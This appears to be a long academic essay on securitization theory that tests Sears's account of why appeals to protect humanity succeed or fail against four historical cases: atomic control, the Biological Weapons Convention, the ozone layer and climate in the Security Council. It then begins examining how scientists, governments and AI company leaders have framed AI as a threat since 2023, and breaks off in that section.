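A stable distribution of power favours humanity securitization. When no great power expects another to overtake it soon, its leaders can accept limits without much fear of locking in a losing position. When the balance is shifting, a rising state suspects that the limits are meant to hold it down, and a declining one does not want to give up its remaining advantage, which favours national securitization instead.

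Whether a threat is framed as one to the nation or to humanity depends partly on the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors. The state officials who have to be convinced hear from scientists, diplomats, armed services, intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers. If the most influential groups need a foreign rival to justify their budgets, they will push towards national securitization. Where scientists or disarmament campaigners have real access to the leader, they push towards protecting humanity instead. This fits Roe's view that formal audiences matter more than the general public.

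A president who thinks the weapon could end civilization, and that her counterpart fears this too, has reason to seek an agreement. If she thinks her counterpart is the greater danger, she will probably see any proposal for joint control as a trap.

Sears examined the variables in three detailed studies, on the international control of atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence.

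### Can anyone measure consensus?

A sceptic may suspect that the theory is circular. Sears defines failure as the absence of extraordinary action and attributes it to a lack of consensus among the great powers, which are the ones that would have to act. If a researcher infers consensus from a treaty these powers signed, saying that consensus produced the treaty adds little.

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for evidence of consensus from before anyone acts, in cabinet minutes, instructions to negotiators and leaders' statements to their own officials. Two governments could be said to agree if both name the same threat, say that it endangers humanity and rank it above their rivalry. They might still do nothing, because a legislature refuses or inspection proves impossible. Measuring consensus separately from action would therefore make Sears's claim falsifiable, as a causal claim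 should be.

Sears treated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a case where the great powers did agree. Belfield asks whether it should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. Researchers will record consensus and success if they judge by signatures, but will doubt both if they judge by conduct. The dispute over rival tests of securitization arises here too, except that several governments must now pass each test.

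The three variables are more useful here because a researcher can observe two of them before the outcome is known. Growth rates and military spending indicate whether power is shifting, and budgets and access to the leader indicate which domestic groups have influence. Leaders' beliefs are a weaker variable because the supposed cause is nearly the same as the effect. A leader who already thinks that a weapon threatens humanity more than the rival does has practically accepted humanity securitization.

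There are also few cases. Sears's wider comparison covered ten, of which four concerned nuclear weapons and two the climate. The variables tend to change together, since a shifting balance of power alarms leaders and strengthens the military at home. It is therefore hard to tell from ten overlapping cases which variable matters most. The theory is a good guide to what to look for in a new case, but not a sound basis for estimating the probability of success.

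In his other challenge, Belfield suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of great-power consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union had national reasons to accept limits on these defenses, because each wanted its own missiles to get through. Great powers may therefore reach agreement without humanity securitization having prevailed in either country.

In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) makes the conflict between protecting the nation and protecting humanity look even weaker. He argues that existential security will succeed only if states present it as part of their national interest, which they could honestly do, since a nuclear war that destroyed civilization would destroy them too. On this view, whether a leader names the weapon or the rival as the threat matters more than whether she speaks of the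 nation or of humanity.

### Who gets to speak for humanity?

If humanity securitization succeeds, somebody has to decide what endangers humankind and what people must give up to prevent it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, their response to Sears, worry about who will decide. They regard his framework as itself a securitizing move that constructs a single humanity in need of protection, and they fear that it could legitimate "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

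Hobson and Corry's case is partly historical. People who spoke in the name of humanity and civilization have often excluded others from it, for instance by grouping them with nature as "savages". Today the word "humanity" includes everybody, but it can hide that some people produce much more of the danger than others and that some are much more exposed to it. Their political argument is that in an emergency, whoever has the authority to define humanity and choose how to save it gains a great deal of power. They expect a global security elite to exercise that power through the existing hierarchy of states.

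They also think Sears moved too quickly from threats to risks. A threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk concerns the conditions under which harm might occur later. If governments may take exceptional measures against every such condition, those measures have no obvious limit. Their example is philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading to pervasive global surveillance and policing before any crime. Wæver made a similar complaint in 1995 about those who wanted to widen the concept of security.

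Hobson and Corry doubt that the logic of security stays the same when the referent object changes. Wæver based his model on the way states talked about sovereignty after the Second World War, so applying it elsewhere may carry over those states' habits of secrecy and of dividing people into "us" and "them".

Vuori supports much of this. He finds that macrosecuritizations often conceal who is making them, which lends moral weight to parochial claims, and he calls a state's use of them a power play for the position of a major power. But he points out that they can also work against states. The campaign against nuclear weapons, for example, challenged the sovereignty of the governments that owned them.

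Sears acknowledged this difficulty in a 2020 message quoted by Belfield, in which he asked who defines humanity and for what ends, and admitted that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference". He thought that setting global priorities required a truly global discussion. This is a rather thin reply, but his theory offers a better one. He made success depend on agreement between rivals and gave no single state the right to speak for humankind. The mutual restraint he asked for would fall most heavily on the few states able to destroy everyone else. A government that demands limits for others but exempts itself would not meet that standard.

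I think this answers the fear of one dominant power better than the fear of several acting together.

He counts nuclear non-proliferation among the successes, but its treaty let five recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons while nearly every other state promised not to acquire any. Leaders who invoke national security also gain power by doing so. Hobson and Corry give a reason to check who benefits from a claim made for humanity, but that is not enough reason to prefer claims made for a nation.

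### Other explanations of failure

Sears blames rivalry, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, offer an explanation that would apply even if the great powers got along. Calling something a threat to humanity's existence implies that humanity's time may run out. The system of sovereign states, they argue, depends on the opposite assumption, that time continues indefinitely. Anyone who tries to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change on behalf of humanity therefore also challenges the state system. Policy makers who work within that system tend to "eternalize" the threat, that is, to interpret it as something humanity can live with forever. They then look for ways to manage nuclear weapons, and abolishing them comes to seem unrealistic.

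Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this in the 1940s debates on atomic energy and the debates on climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992. The climate case makes the more interesting comparison with Sears because the Cold War was ending and hostility between Washington and Moscow was unusually low. If rivalry alone explained the outcome, those years should have been promising for cooperation. Sears could reply that the distribution of power was unstable while the Soviet Union was falling apart, or that domestic industries stood in the way. Both replies are plausible, which again shows how many different explanations his three variables allow.

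The rival account is weak because both of its cases are failures. Governments working within the same system of sovereign states did agree to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Perhaps eternalization sets in only when the remedy would require a deep change in that system, as world control of atomic energy would have. That would be a useful refinement, but testing it would require studying successes as well as failures.

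Nuclear powers rely on deterrence even though its failure could destroy them, and their leaders have said publicly that nobody can win a nuclear war. Lewis-Jones concludes that survival cannot be what guides them. He explains their behavior by *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Deterrence is a dangerous routine, but it confirms a state's identity as a nuclear power, and so does having a familiar enemy. He cites NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Because disarmament would take that identity away, he proposes replacing it with another through a "common security" arrangement, in which former adversaries seek safety together.

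The puzzle may be less deep than he thinks. A government can care only about survival and still keep its weapons if it believes that giving them up while a rival cheats would be more dangerous. Even if it has misjudged the odds, its motive is still survival. Showing that identity matters separately would require cases in which leaders thought disarmament was safer and still refused it.

In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones describes the problem in terms closer to Sears's. Nuclear deterrence is already the product of a successful securitization, with the state as its referent object. Anyone who wants to securitize humanity has to overcome that older claim, along with the budgets, doctrines and careers built around it.

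Timing is central to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defence around the weapons, and getting rid of them had become costly and difficult.

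Once a weapon is in place, each generation has reasons to leave the problem to the next. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because people alive now get most of the benefit while much of the expected harm falls in the distant future. Surveys cited in the summary of the 2026 article fit this quite well. Many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a worry for later and something they could do nothing about. If they are typical, a speaker can convince an audience that humanity is in danger without getting it to demand anything.

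## What happened when earlier dangers were called threats to humanity?

Between 1944 and 2021, scientists, presidents and small island states described nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the loss of the ozone layer and climate change as dangers that reached beyond any one nation. The results ranged from an arms race to one of the most successful treaties in history. The ozone and climate cases test Sears's view that great-power rivalry decides the outcome. The Cold War rivals agreed on ozone, and the dispute over climate had as much to do with wealth as with military power.

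### Atomic energy, 1944 to 1946

The first warnings about the atomic bomb came from physicists and reached only a handful of people. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August of an arms race after the war. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years; the Soviet Union took almost five. After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and they formed groups to campaign for international control. Many people believed the scientists, partly because the public had just lived through a world war and expected the next one to be atomic.

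Politicians soon made the same argument. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that mankind now had "means of destruction hitherto unknown", that there could be no adequate military defence against them, and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

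American officials were not consistent about whose survival was at stake. The State Department committee under Dean Acheson had instructions to find the safeguards necessary "to protect this Government". The consultants who did most of its work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), wrote more broadly in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* of "protecting mankind from the evils of atomic warfare". But they also appealed to the national interest, arguing that the American monopoly would disappear and that a country reluctant to strike first would then be at a disadvantage. They saw no conflict between the two aims, because they thought the same policy would serve both.

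The Acheson-Lilienthal report started from the view that inspectors could not police atomic programmes that remained under national control. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material, and would carry out all the dangerous work itself. This would make inspection much easier, because any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its facilities across several countries, so that no single power could seize them all if the scheme collapsed.

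The United States would give up its secrets and its facilities in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival as much as one year of a five-year effort. Meanwhile, the United States could keep making bombs, and the report set no date for it to stop.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech given on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) told the Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" and that the delegates represented "the peoples of the world" as well as their governments. The speech is a nearly perfect example of a securitizing move, with the bomb as the named threat and everyone as the referent object.

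Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its role in mining and refining. He added swift penalties for violators, which no great power could veto in the Security Council. He justified this by the lack of time, since a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, and "to delay may be to die." The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working.

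The Soviet reply, Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, came five days later and reversed the order by proposing that states ban atomic weapons at once. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a plan in which states with atomic bombs would destroy them within three months, each state would punish its own violators, and the Security Council veto would stay. Gromyko too appealed to humanity, calling violations a crime against it.

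Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the American plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were its uranium deposits and the state of its research, both unknown to Washington. Baruch wanted a survey of raw materials at the start, so Moscow would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan was no fairer, because the United States would have had to destroy its arsenal before anyone knew how to check that others were not building one.

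Neither the US nor the Soviet government waited for the diplomats. Stalin began a crash programme in August 1945. In July 1946 the US Navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, and on 1 August Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that kept atomic secrets even from Britain, a wartime partner in the project. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention ended the plan's chances. It tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Governments did take extraordinary measures in response to the warnings about the bomb, but they took them to protect nations rather than humanity.

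Soviet documents cast doubt on whether Stalin ever considered a deal. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet physicist complained that his delegation seemed to oppose any verification. Molotov then suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto, so the proposal conceded less than it appeared to. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb supports it.

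The Americans were hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The US Department of Energy's official history, *Negotiating International Control*, concludes that neither side showed any willingness to change its position. American officials also feared the Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was going home, and they did not want to give up the bomb without firm controls.

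All this fits Sears's theory rather well, but it also fits other explanations. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bomber crews where to find Soviet factories, and Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have avoided this problem. Even if both governments had sincerely feared for humanity, they would still have had to solve it. Domestic politics also hurt the international plan, because scientists spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme, which left them less time to work on the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it.

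The people who mattered probably had not accepted the claim either. Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power. Many American officials thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Most of these leaders thought the end of civilization was a long way off; they had not judged it a lesser danger than a rival. If so, Baruch's speech failed at an earlier point than Sears suggests, because its most important audiences never believed there was an emergency.

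Some people who believed that nuclear weapons threatened humanity proposed war or the threat of it. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum: the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan, or the United States would drop atomic bombs on its nuclear facilities. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with a long record of opposing war, argued in one speech that an American attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb was the only way to prevent a far worse war later. Truman did neither, for reasons including war-weariness, poor intelligence and a very small stock of bombs. So Hobson and Corry's worry about what people might do in humanity's name was already realistic in the 1940s.

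### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. He warned that they could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction." The referent object in his statement was humanity, and the named threat was a class of weapons. The measure was unusual because the United States would destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research without waiting for other countries to do the same.

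Before Nixon raised the subject, Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968 and presented a draft treaty in July 1969. That same month, UN Secretary-General U Thant published an expert report on chemical and biological arms. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with the two kinds of weapon together until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and they state in the preamble that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

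The Convention created no inspection body. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused government may hold a veto. Like the earlier treaties Baruch described in 1946, the Convention relied on "simple renunciation" and failed.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, broke it almost from the start. In 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes, and expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and for more than a decade outsiders could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence. Talks on a verification system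 ran from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The lack of enforcement is still a standard complaint, for example in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Global Threats of Biological Weapons and the West's Vulnerability* (2025). Giordano (2025) argues in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* that governance is falling behind the technology.

Scholars disagree about why states accepted the ban. Sears counts the Convention as a case of great-power agreement in the contest over humanity securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, say instead that states first dismantled their programmes for national-security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. They use the case to illustrate what they call a positive linkage, where a measure that one state takes for its own safety also makes others safer. On their account,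 the United States wanted to keep its adversaries from acquiring the weapons, and the whole world became less exposed to biological attack as a result.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite no evidence for this sequence, but the American record largely supports them on motive. Nixon made his decision after a review in which his National Security Council considered what the weapons were good for. Germ weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could cover enormous areas, which gave a rich nuclear power reason to worry. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the administration, pointed out that America had little need of such weapons and much to gain from keeping them away from countries that could not afford anything else. William Safire, who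 wrote speeches for Nixon, remembered him saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. On a White House tape from the day of the signing in 1972, Nixon tells Henry Kissinger that the treaty does not mean anything.

A president who thought the Convention protected humanity from destruction would probably not have talked about it like that. His public words about mankind may have been sincere in 1969, but he gave up little by saying them, because his advisers had already told him that the country could do without the weapons.

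Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's account also needs some correction in light of the records. Diplomacy and disarmament overlapped, because the British draft came four months before Nixon's announcement. Britain had abandoned its offensive programme in the 1950s, so the order they describe holds for Britain and roughly for the United States, but not for the Soviet Union, which dismantled nothing. Since the Soviet programme grew after 1972, it is also hard to be confident that the danger of biological attack fell over the next twenty years.

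Sears's reading is supported only by an agreement on paper between two of the three states he counts as great powers. China, the third, stayed outside the Convention until 1984. According to former Soviet weapons scientists, people in their programme assumed that the Americans had merely hidden theirs. Sears's theory predicts that this kind of suspicion will defeat humanity securitization, so it explains the cheating better than it explains the treaty.

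### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and life on land would be in serious danger without it. Anyone who wanted to could therefore describe CFCs as a threat to the survival of life on earth.

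Some campaigners did call ozone depletion a threat to humanity, but the governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol mostly talked about skin cancer, cataracts and crops. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, without controls, Americans alive then or born before 2075 would suffer more than 150 million additional cases of skin cancer and more than three million deaths. These numbers are frightening, but they describe a public health problem. The named threat was a group of industrial chemicals that nobody had released with hostile intent.

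Governments dealt with ozone loss through ordinary regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that required little more than cooperation on research, and two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It gave poorer countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Its preamble includes the phrase "precautionary measures", and members review the treaty regularly so that they can change the limits as the science develops. In the terms of securitization theory, this was a risk framing because it treated ozone loss as a possible harm to manage over time, without an enemy or an emergency.

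The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, after which China and India joined. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty. According to the scientific assessment the UN published in January 2023, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

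The usual explanation is that the chemicals were easy to replace. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s because there was no market for anything more expensive. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it endorsed international limits. European governments, whose own producers were less prepared, suspected that the Americans were trying to capture the market. This rivalry was commercial, so negotiators could deal with it by adjusting dates and percentages. The Soviet Union obtained a clause that let it count factories already being built under its five-year plan.

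It is difficult to say that substitutes simply caused the treaty, because no replacement for the refrigerator gases was on sale in 1987. Companies invested heavily in developing replacements because they now expected limits. Cheap substitutes did make agreement easier, but their price also fell because of the agreement.

The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the Protocol would cost the United States roughly $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly from deaths avoided. By the same estimate, the country would have gained more than $1 trillion even if no other country had cut its emissions. Economists might have disputed the value that the agency placed on a life, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that a different value would hardly have mattered. A government with these figures could have signed out of self-interest, without any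 sense of duty to humanity.

Alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole probably helped as well, though it seems to have done more to tighten the Montreal treaty than to create it. When delegates met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and the negotiators largely left it out of their calculations. The proof came over the following months, along with satellite pictures that let everyone see the damage, in time for the much stricter limits of 1990.

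### Climate change in the Security Council, 2007 to 2021

In April 2007 Margaret Beckett, the British Foreign Secretary, chaired the Security Council's first debate on climate change, in which more than 50 delegations spoke. The Council is the only UN body that can order states to act and authorize force if they refuse, so bringing an issue there is about as clear a way as diplomacy allows to claim that it is a matter of security. Beckett presented climate change as a problem of collective security for the whole world.

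The speakers were concerned with the survival of different things. European governments mostly spoke of international peace, and of drought and migration making wars more likely in poor countries. The Pacific island states spoke of their own survival. Their representative said in 2007 that the dangers they faced were no less serious than guns and bombs, which is not an exaggeration for countries that may lose most of their land to the sea. Claims about humanity as a whole came later and less often. In February 2021 the broadcaster David Attenborough told the Council by video that people could lose everything that gives them security, including food and fresh water.

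Defining the threat proved even harder. If greenhouse gases are the danger, the countries that emitted most of them are responsible, and these include several permanent members of the Council. Speakers usually avoided this difficulty by calling climate change a "threat multiplier", a condition that makes conflicts worse. But this moved attention from the countries that burn coal and oil to the fragile states that suffer the consequences, which the island states had not intended.

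The proposed measures were very modest. In 2011 the president of Nauru, speaking for the Pacific islands, asked for a UN special representative on climate and security. The Security Council issued a statement saying that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace. In 2017 it mentioned climate among the causes of instability around Lake Chad. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger put forward a draft that would have been the Council's first general resolution on the subject, and 113 states sponsored it. The draft asked the UN to consider climate in its conflict prevention work and asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years, but it did not limit any country's emissions.

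On 13 December 2021, twelve members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution on climate change and security. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto because Russia is a permanent member.

Great-power rivalry may explain part of this, since relations between Russia and the West were already very bad. Russia's oil and gas sales may be another reason. But India is not one of Sears's great powers and had good relations with most of the sponsors, so its reasons are more informative. Its ambassador argued that climate belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every country has a say, and that the draft would move decisions to a body that a few states dominate. He also complained that rich countries had not delivered the climate funding they had promised. China had said much the same in 2007, when its delegate called climate change essentially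 a question of sustainable development. But China accepted that states had to work together. Vuori quotes Xi Jinping as saying in 2021 that no country could solve a global problem by itself.

These governments rejected the security frame and the authority it would have given the Council. Governments had meanwhile reached the Paris Agreement of 2015 through ordinary negotiations. That is some evidence for India's view of the proper forum, though not strong evidence, because each country chooses its own target under the agreement and faces no penalty for missing it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov count every attempt so far to macrosecuritize climate change or nuclear weapons as a failure. Their explanation, that policy makers "eternalize" such threats, is compatible with India's, but India's is simpler and rests on what its diplomats said at the time.

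### Comparing the outcomes

| | Atomic energy | Biological weapons | Ozone layer | Climate in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Scientists, then Baruch | Britain, Nixon | Chemists, environment officials | Britain, Germany, island states |
| Whose survival | Humanity, and the United States | Humanity in public, the nation in private | Mostly human health, not survival | World peace, island nations, sometimes humanity |
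| Named threat | The bomb | Germ weapons | Industrial chemicals | A warming climate that worsens conflict |
| Proposal | World ownership of dangerous plants | A ban without inspection | Gradual cuts with reviews | Reports and conflict prevention |
| What states did | Built more bombs | Signed, and one cheated massively | Phased the chemicals out | Vetoed the draft resolution |
| Other explanation | Inspection would expose Soviet targets | Nuclear states could spare the weapons | Low cost and new substitutes | Fear of giving the Council more power |

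States did not adopt extraordinary measures on humanity's behalf in any of these cases. Baruch's Authority would have qualified, since governments would have handed part of their industry to an international owner, but it was never created. States negotiated the two treaties through normal diplomacy.

These cases do not show that talk of survival does harm, even though the most dramatic speech preceded the worst result and the least dramatic campaign achieved the most. People tend to invoke survival when a problem looks too hard for ordinary bargaining. A calmer speech in June 1946 would very likely have failed too, because Baruch was trying to take the most powerful weapon in existence away from the only country that had it, whereas the ozone negotiators wanted companies to change the gas in refrigerators.

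The sacrifice required of states and industries predicts the outcomes better than how anyone described the danger. The United States could do without germ weapons, and industry could do without CFCs. Neither superpower was willing to give up nuclear weapons, and the oil exporters and industrializing countries did not want a body they could not control to have authority over their energy. This explanation does not depend on securitization theory, but it does not easily explain the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons and could have given up its anthrax as easily as the Americans did, yet built a much larger programme instead. Suspicion of the other side seems to have mattered there, as Sears would expect.

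A warning can also lower the cost of a remedy over several years, even if it persuades nobody to pay the original cost. DuPont resumed work on CFC substitutes because it expected governments to act, and governments were considering action because chemists had raised the alarm. Baruch wanted agreement within months, which was too soon for a warning to have this effect.

Four well-known cases spread over eight decades are not enough to separate these influences. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the long atomic episode as a single observation, in which one large shock might have changed the result, and they advise learning more from the decisions along the way than from the ending. On that approach, Nixon's private remarks about the Convention are better evidence of the effect of calling a danger a threat to humanity than his support for it. In none of the four cases did the leaders of all the great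 powers sincerely believe that humanity was in danger while the remedy required a large sacrifice from each of them. That combination would be the most informative, and there is no evidence from these cases of what leaders would do in it.

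## Who has called AI an existential threat, and whose survival did they invoke?

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and governments have called AI a danger, but they disagree about what it endangers. Some think AI itself could kill or overpower people everywhere. Others worry mainly that a rival country will build the best systems first. The Chinese government also worries that chatbots may spread ideas that weaken Communist Party rule. Several speakers move between these positions, sometimes within a single essay.

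### Scientists who speak for humanity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known claim, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. The referent object is humanity and the named threat is AI.

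Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as macrosecuritization based on a threat, because it names extinction and compares AI to dangers that governments have treated as exceptional. That seems generous, since a securitizing move in the 1998 framework demands extraordinary action and the statement asks for no particular measure. Its vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, because someone who wanted a treaty and someone who wanted a bigger research budget could both agree to it.

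The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. In their Beijing statement of March 2024, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and recalled that scientists and governments had worked together to prevent nuclear disaster during the Cold War. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, also quote the demands the group made at its Oxford meeting in October 2023. The scientists wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to immediately shut down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross these lines. Companies would spend at least a third of their AI research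 budgets on safety.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the dialogues as a risk framing, arguing that the scientists wanted AI on governments' ordinary agendas and did not call for extraordinary measures. But a power to shut down a private company's product everywhere is more exceptional than anything in the extinction statement, which they put in the stronger category. They seem to have judged the two texts more by their tone than by their demands.

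They also misleadingly treat these statements as the work of organizations based in the United States. Wasil and Durgin's list of major signatories includes Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, as well as Stuart Russell from California and Yoshua Bengio from Montreal. This mix of nationalities matters because a claim about humanity is harder to dismiss in Washington or Beijing when people from both countries make it together, although none of the signatories could make commitments on behalf of a government.

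### Twenty-five American texts

Much of what researchers know about the language of AI and security comes from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's study of 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical experts, and CNN and the New York Times. The government texts had to deal explicitly with AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The researchers labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary". Most of the codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first round of reading. They used software to count how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

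They distinguish three kinds of language about AI. Threat language supports exceptional measures, and risk language supports precautions and safety margins. In the language of ordinary politics, AI is something a government can manage and weigh against other goods. Only two of the 25 texts fell into this last category, one of them a 2024 State Department statement.

"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" occurred 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" occurred 66 times together with "risk" but only once with "adversary", while "militarization" occurred 18 times with "adversary". "Catastrophic" occurred 41 times with "control" and 19 times with "regulation", but never with "militarization". In this collection, writers tended to discuss catastrophe together with controlling AI, and military uses together with rivals.

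Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells illustrate the split by comparing a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, with President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all the codings in the Commission's report and "regulation" 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in the order. In the Commission's report, the United States is the referent object and China is the named threat.

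They may have coded a different report from the one they cite. Their reference list gives the Commission's interim report of November 2019, but they say the document mentions China 696 times. The interim report has only about a hundred pages, so that would be roughly seven mentions a page. The Commission's final report, published in March 2021, has more than 700 pages and would fit the number much better. If they did code the final report, the percentages come from a document published after Biden took office. This would matter for their suggestion that threat language was more common under Donald Trump's first administration and risk language under Biden. They call the evidence for this inconclusive in any case, and point out that Trump's 2020 order on AI in the federal government was closer to risk language.

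Their preferred explanation is that each institution talks about AI in the way its job requires. A commission on national security writes about defence, and a White House that has to direct dozens of departments writes about rules. This is plausible, but it means the comparison partly measures each document's purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a briefing for Congress, had the highest share of "militarization" that they report, at 43.7%. Its purpose was to explain the military uses of AI to legislators, which a writer can do without asking anyone to suspend the normal rules. Calm vocabulary doesn't guarantee ordinary measures either, since Biden based his order's reporting rules for companies on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute.

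The study has other limits. Two researchers picked 25 texts by hand and looked for government documents that already discussed AI as a danger, so the study cannot show how common such language is in everything American officials say about AI. They report no check by a second coder. Long documents contribute far more to the totals than one-sentence statements. The researchers studied only what speakers said, so they have evidence of securitizing moves but none about whether an audience accepted them.

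Technical experts do not always invoke the survival of humanity as a whole. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, presented the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the main danger to it.

### Amodei's two dangers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has combined both kinds of claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a 38-page essay from January 2026 in which he wrote that humanity was entering a passage that would "test who we are as a species". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of AI models, something he says would have made little sense in 2023.

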